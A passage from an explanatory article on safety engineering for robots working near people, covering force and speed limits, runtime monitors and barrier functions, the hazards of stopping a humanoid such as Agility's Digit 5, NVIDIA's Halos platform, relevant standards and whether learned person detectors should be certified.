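Another approach is to keep the contact mild if the robot does touch someone. ISO/TS 15066 sets force limits for different parts of the body, based largely on when pressure starts to hurt. The limit for the chest and the hand is 140 newtons of steady force, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and twice that for a brief knock. It also limits pressure, because the same force does more harm through a narrow edge.

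To turn the force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the body as a spring:

*v* = *F*/√(*μk*), with 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ₕ + 1/*m*ᵣ

*F* is the permitted force, *k* is the stiffness of the body part, and *m*ₕ and *m*ᵣ are the effective masses of the body part and the robot. The chest is treated as having an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. If the moving parts of an arm have an effective mass of 12 kilograms, *μ* is 9.2 kilograms and the arm may hit the chest at up to 280/√(9.2 × 25,000) = 0.58 metres per second.

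That is fast enough for many assembly jobs, provided the person can move away. For a hand lying on a table, which can't move away, the same formula gives about 15 centimetres per second, using the lower limit of 140 newtons and the hand's greater stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre. Even this speed is slightly too high, because the motor may keep pushing after the first contact.

Force limits need no camera, so they can still protect people when learned perception fails. But they depend on proprioception and correct settings. If an operator sets the load to 1 kilogram and the arm picks up 10, the arm will hit harder than the calculation allows. The limits are also set for blunt, cool objects, so they offer little protection from a knife or a pan of hot oil.

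They also suit heavy machines badly. If a humanoid and its crate weigh 90 kilograms together, the same formula allows the robot to bump into someone's chest at no more than about 0.34 metres per second, a quarter of normal walking speed. 杨 reports in *英伟达发布Halos软件，加速人形机器人商业化安全认证* that Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, argues that makers can't escape the problem by building weak robots, because these couldn't do useful work. The arithmetic supports this for warehouse work, but not for a small robot that folds napkins.

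### Letting a verified controller take over

Fences and force limits constrain the robot in the same way whatever it is doing. Runtime assurance intervenes only when the learned policy's next action would be unsafe. A monitor checks each command before the robot executes it and, when needed, switches control to a simple, verified controller. The monitor has to switch early enough for this backup controller to bring the robot to a safe state.

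For example, a gripper moves at 1 metre per second towards the edge of the space it may use, and the backup controller can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, so the gripper needs 20 centimetres to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the gripper covers 10 centimetres between checks. At 35 centimetres from the edge, the monitor can let the policy continue, since the gripper will still have 25 centimetres left at the next check. At 25 centimetres, the monitor has to interrupt the policy, even halfway through a half-second chunk of movements, because by the next check the gripper would have only 15 centimetres left, too little to stop in.

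The great advantage is that engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup, without having to understand the policy. But people move, unlike the edge of a workspace, so a monitor that keeps the gripper away from a hand is only as reliable as its measurement of the hand's position. If that measurement comes from the same network the policy uses, one missed detection makes both fail.

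A control barrier function works more gradually, by trimming unsafe commands instead of replacing the controller. The engineer defines a number *h* that is zero or positive as long as the robot is safe. For a robot that must stay half a metre from people, *h* could be *d* − 0.5, where *d* is the distance in metres. The rule is that *h* may shrink only in proportion to its size:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

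If the robot moves straight towards a person who is also walking towards it, and it can change speed almost at once, this becomes a speed limit:

*v*ᵣ ≤ *α*(*d* − 0.5) − *v*ₕ

With *α* = 2 per second and a person standing still 1.5 metres away, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second. If the person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the limit falls to 0.4. A policy command of 0.3 then passes unchanged, while a command of 1 is reduced to 0.4. In a full system, an optimiser finds the permitted command closest to the policy's command and accounts for braking.

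To allow for imperfect sensing, the engineer subtracts the largest possible measurement error from the measured distance. If the person might be 0.2 metres closer than measured, the calculation uses 1.3 metres instead of 1.5, and the limit falls to 2 × 0.8 − 1.6 = 0, so the robot has to stop. With this margin, the mathematical guarantee holds only if the error never exceeds 0.2 metres. A learned detector might be accurate to 5 centimetres in 999 cases and miss the person altogether in the next, which no finite margin can cover.

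| Protection | What the sensors must get right | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Fence with an interlock | Whether the gate is open | Someone who climbs over |
| Light curtain or laser scanner | Whether anything crosses a boundary | A hand that passes outside the beams |
| Separation monitoring | The distance to each person, within a known margin and delay | A person the system never detects |
| Force and speed limits | The robot's own speed, load and contact force | A sharp tool, or a robot that falls |
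| Runtime assurance | The positions of the robot and everything it must avoid | A hand missing from the measured scene |
| Barrier function | The same, with an error below a fixed bound | An error above the bound |

### When the safety function has to recognise people

The classical answer works best when a safety function can treat everything as a person. On a warehouse humanoid, it often can't. The robot has to bring its hands within centimetres of a shelf to lift a crate, but it must keep well over a metre from a worker. A scanner that outputs only distances gives the same reading for a shelf and a person at the same distance. Someone could mark the shelves on a map, but pallets, carts and other robots move around. So the safety function has to recognise people, and engineers now use trained networks for this.

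Agility's Digit 5 relies on this kind of recognition. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says the robot should be able to share a space with people "at a safe distance without relying on barriers", which the company calls cooperative safety. It doesn't promise safe physical contact. The robot detects people using an onboard computer, NVIDIA's IGX Thor. The company's press release, quoted in Pearl's *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (2026), says the robot can also avoid people on its own instead of stopping or sitting down.

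Agility is also adding protection from outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant from its partner FORT Robotics that lets a supervisor stop a robot immediately, as well as systems that use sensors around the building. The pendant is useful because it doesn't depend on learned perception, but someone has to notice the danger first, and nobody can watch 500 robots that closely.

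Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, so it has no record in ordinary use. In the McKinsey interview, the speaker calls working safely near people a hard problem and adds, "but we have solved it". Agility co-founder Damion Shelton set a better standard in March, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data" (Shelton, 2026, *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*). For Digit 5, such data would include how often the detector misses a person who is crouching, partly hidden or carrying a large box.

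### Why stopping a humanoid is dangerous

An ordinary robot arm bolted to the floor becomes safer when its power goes off, because brakes lock its joints. A two-legged humanoid stays upright only by constantly moving its joints, so it can fall when it loses power. ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers such machines, which "could become unstable in the absence of power".

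Agility ran into this problem with an earlier Digit. It had added an external safety controller, but when the robot lost contact with the controller, it fell, which could itself injure someone. The company then moved a safety controller into the robot and had the robot make a controlled stop before the power goes off.

Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes a category 1 stop as keeping power to the motors while the machine slows down, then removing it. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. For a press or a saw, the choice often depends on which stops the machine sooner. But a category 0 stop may cause a 70-kilogram humanoid to fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

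A standing robot falls quickly when its power goes off. If a stiff robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor is leaning by 2 degrees when it loses power, it will lean by about 27 degrees one second later. If it is 1.75 metres tall and falls like a solid post, its head will hit the floor at roughly 7 metres per second. A real robot may crumple at the knees and land more gently, but it would still hit anyone beside it far faster than the 0.34 metres per second in the force calculation.

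Sitting down first is sensible because a seated robot has little height left to fall. But sitting takes time, which increases the required separation distance. If the robot in the earlier example takes 2 seconds to reach a stable sitting position instead of 0.4 seconds to stop, the walking person covers 1.6 × 2.3 = 3.68 metres, and the required distance rises from 1.82 to 4.38 metres. The detector must then find people reliably at more than 4 metres, in an aisle where shelves hide much of the view. Stopping upright would require less distance, but the robot would still need power and working balance control for as long as someone stood next to it.

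A humanoid has to keep its balance while it stops, which also makes its safety function less separate from the rest of the robot. On a fixed arm, the brakes work even if the main controller has crashed. A humanoid's controlled stop needs the motors, the joint sensors and some balancing software. If one of these caused the emergency, the stop may fail for the same reason. The verified backup controller that runtime assurance requires is also much harder to build when it has to keep a two-legged robot balanced.

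### What NVIDIA's Halos does

Halos is a set of hardware and software that NVIDIA adapted from its work on automated cars and launched for robots in June 2026. NVIDIA describes its central idea as running AI and safety logic on the same chip but keeping them apart. The IGX Thor computer contains a "safety island", a group of processors with its own power and clocks. If the main processors overheat or crash, the island can still trigger a stop.

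This isolation protects well against a crashed computer but is less effective when the perception is wrong. The network that detects people needs far more computing power than the logic that decides whether to stop, so it runs outside the safety island. If the network reports an empty aisle while someone is kneeling there, the safety island will receive that wrong result intact. Redundant clocks and memory checks can't help because no part has failed.

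NVIDIA's open-source design for external cameras includes a program called the Safety AI Monitor that tries to catch such errors. It looks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike those in training, such as when the lights in a warehouse go dim. If it raises an alarm, the system returns to a safer mode. Like other monitors for unfamiliar input, it won't raise an alarm when the network misses a person in an ordinary-looking picture.

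The company's main example is a forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own sensors tend to mistake cargo and walls for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. Cameras in the building watch the loading area, and if they detect nobody there while the forklift is inside a trailer, the system mutes the forklift's onboard safety system. The onboard system comes back on when the cameras detect a worker entering the area.

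Muting a forklift's onboard protection while external cameras monitor the area may well be efficient, and losing the cameras restores that protection. But muting also makes a missed detection more dangerous. The external cameras would normally add a second chance to find a person, but during muting they are the main chance, so someone who was already crouching behind a pallet when the forklift entered may have no protection left. Muting should therefore require positive evidence that the whole area is visible and empty, not just the lack of a detection.

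The design also includes a component that combines events from several cameras and forwards them only if they meet a high confidence threshold. A high threshold is right for concluding that the area is clear, but it makes the system miss more people who enter. Developers can change this logic, and they should use a much lower threshold for events that restore protection than for those that remove it.

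### What independent bodies have certified

Company documents on robot safety use several easily confused words. A component can be "capable" of a safety level, a laboratory can "inspect" it, and a certification body can "certify" the finished machine. For Digit and Halos, outside approval has mostly covered parts, concepts or one site.

| What | Outside check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
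| An earlier Digit at one customer's warehouse | Passed a field inspection by a recognised US test laboratory | Other sites, and work without barriers |
| NVIDIA's forklift example | TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, inspected the safety concept | How often a finished system misses people |
| IGX Thor, Halos OS and the sensor link | TÜV Rheinland was inspecting them at the launch in June 2026 | The robot maker's own detector |
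| Digit 5 | NVIDIA's own laboratory inspects its safety software and AI parts | Final certification by a third party, which comes later |

The warehouse inspection took place at a customer's fulfilment site in 2025. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* says such inspections cover mechanical, electrical and interaction hazards. The company calls the result proof that Digit is ready for real-world applications, but also says the evaluations are site-specific. Every Digit deployed at the time worked behind barriers, so the inspection is not evidence that Digit 5 can work safely without them.

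Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* reported in June that TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the three main components of NVIDIA's platform for certification. An NVIDIA product brief from the same month already lists a TÜV Rheinland inspection report among the supporting documents. The brief describes the hardware as "compatible up to" level 2 for random faults under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety electronics, and level 3 for the safety island. These levels correspond roughly to performance levels d and e. The inspection and these levels concern how the company developed the parts and how the parts handle faults. The brief does not report how often any detector misses people.

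NVIDIA's inspection laboratory is harder to classify. NVIDIA also sells the platform, and the laboratory inspects whether customers have used it correctly. But ANAB, an American accreditation body, has examined the laboratory's competence and procedures and approved it under an international standard for inspection bodies, and NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* calls its reviews independent. The laboratory's certificate can save a later certifier a lot of work, but it shouldn't count as the independent verdict.

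When NVIDIA launched Halos in June 2026, Digit's safety software and AI parts had not yet gone through final third-party certification, which isn't surprising for a robot due to ship in 2027. But until an outside certifier has assessed how well Digit 5 detects people, the case for removing the barriers depends on the maker's own claims.

### What the rules require

ISO 10218:2025, which covers industrial robots and their installation, is the most developed of the relevant standards. Besides separation and force limits, its first part has requirements for emergency stops, stopping distances, fault detection and cybersecurity. Its methods mostly rely on safety sensors having a known range, resolution and response time, as laser scanners do. A neural network has a known response time, but the range at which it can detect a person depends on the light, the person's clothing and its training data.

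The draft ISO 25785-1 should fill the gap for robots that balance. In June 2026 it was at the committee stage, where experts were still reviewing the text. The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so a humanoid in a home or a shop would need a different standard. A planned second part would cover integrating these robots into a particular site. Agility and NVIDIA are helping to write the draft. They know more than almost anyone about how such robots fail, but they also benefit from rules that their own products can meet.

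Carmakers have gone further with hazards that arise when nothing is broken. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Developers who follow it sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, reduce the risk in known hazardous situations, and search for unknown ones. The Tempe crash is an example of such a hazard, because the driving system reported no sensor faults. The standard doesn't set a permitted rate of misses, so each company has to choose and defend its own.

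ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. Under it, developers should derive specific safety requirements for the learned component, show that the training and test data cover the intended conditions, assemble the evidence into an argument, and keep monitoring after release. Neither document applies to factory robots, but the same reasoning is easy to apply to them. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification with a similar purpose for AI in other machines, is in preparation.

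Researchers have been slow to adopt even the existing standards. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that the use of key safety standards lagged behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with standards or security.

Standards are generally voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. In the United States, no agency has to approve a workplace robot before it is sold, but employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards. Large warehouse operators also ask for inspections like the one Digit passed.

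The European Union is stricter. Its Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a government, must take part in assessing a short list of higher-risk products. The list includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in, if the systems perform safety functions.

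How the rule applies to a robot like Digit 5 depends on what "self-evolving" means. It could mean only systems that continue to learn after delivery, or any safety function whose behaviour came from machine learning. Many makers train a detector and freeze it before shipping, and the narrow reading would exclude those detectors. The broad reading makes more sense for protecting people, since a frozen network can also miss a kneeling worker, but the narrow one is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words.

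The rule also depends on whether the learned part performs a safety function. A learned detector that decides when to stop the arm may perform one, but a VLA that only moves the arm does not if a light curtain stops it. This gives makers a reason to keep safety simple where they can, which is probably a good effect of the law even if its drafters intended something else.

### Should anyone certify a learned detector?

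Opponents can point out that the existing grades were made for parts that wear out or break. A certifier can calculate how often two relays will stick at the same time, but not how often a network will miss someone in a posture that no test included. Testing can estimate the rate for postures that engineers thought of. Proving a rate as low as level d requires through ordinary operation would take millions of hours, and the maker will have retrained the network several times by then.

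A detector with a good average rate can still miss the same person every time, and since all 500 robots in a fleet run the same network, they will all miss that person. Two copies of a network given the same picture will always make the same mistake, unlike two relays from the same factory, which rarely fail in the same second.

Certificates can also mislead buyers. A level d safety controller and a certified computer do not show that a robot will miss a person less than once in a million hours, but a buyer who reads that the robot has them may conclude that it will.

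Supporters can answer that refusing to certify learned detectors won't keep robots that use them away from people, and may leave those robots without any agreed test. To get certified, makers would have to state the conditions in which the detector works, measure its misses and report problems. Agility supports requiring measurable performance, including the detection of failures, and monitoring of robots in use to find conditions that the developers didn't anticipate. Both requirements are reasonable, although the company's support for them would be more convincing if it published its numbers.

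Simple safety functions can also fail to protect people. The die-casting operator who died in 1984 got past a rail with a working interlock, and a scanner near the floor can't detect someone leaning in above it. Workers bypass devices that stop the machine too often. If a learned detector cuts needless stops and people therefore leave it switched on, it could prevent more injuries than a simpler device with a better grade. That is plausible, but nobody has yet collected the workplace injury data to test it for humanoids.

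The better argument for certification is that the detector only has to reach level d in combination with a plain distance sensor, which stops the robot for anything in its walking path. Suppose the detector misses one approach in 10,000, and the distance sensor fails to act in time in one of every 1,000 of those cases. Together they miss one approach in 10 million. At ten approaches an hour, that is one miss per million hours, the upper limit on the failure rate for level d. The detector lets the robot keep working near shelves and slow down early for people, while the distance sensor prevents most of the harm when the detector is wrong.

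The calculation holds only if the two sensors fail for different reasons, but a person behind a crate may be hidden from both. It also doesn't cover the moments when the robot reaches into a shelf and has to ignore nearby objects. The arms would then need to move slowly enough for force limits to protect a hand. A robot built this way would be slower than one that relied entirely on its detector, so the owner would get less work from it every shift.

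On balance, certifying learned detectors is justified for narrow, stated conditions, provided that a safety layer without machine learning backs them up and they are reassessed whenever a change to the network affects detection. Present evidence does not support certifying one as a person's only protection from a heavy robot. Any certificate should give the number of missed people per thousand approaches in the worst light the site allows, with separate figures for people who stand, crouch, sit in a wheelchair or are half hidden.
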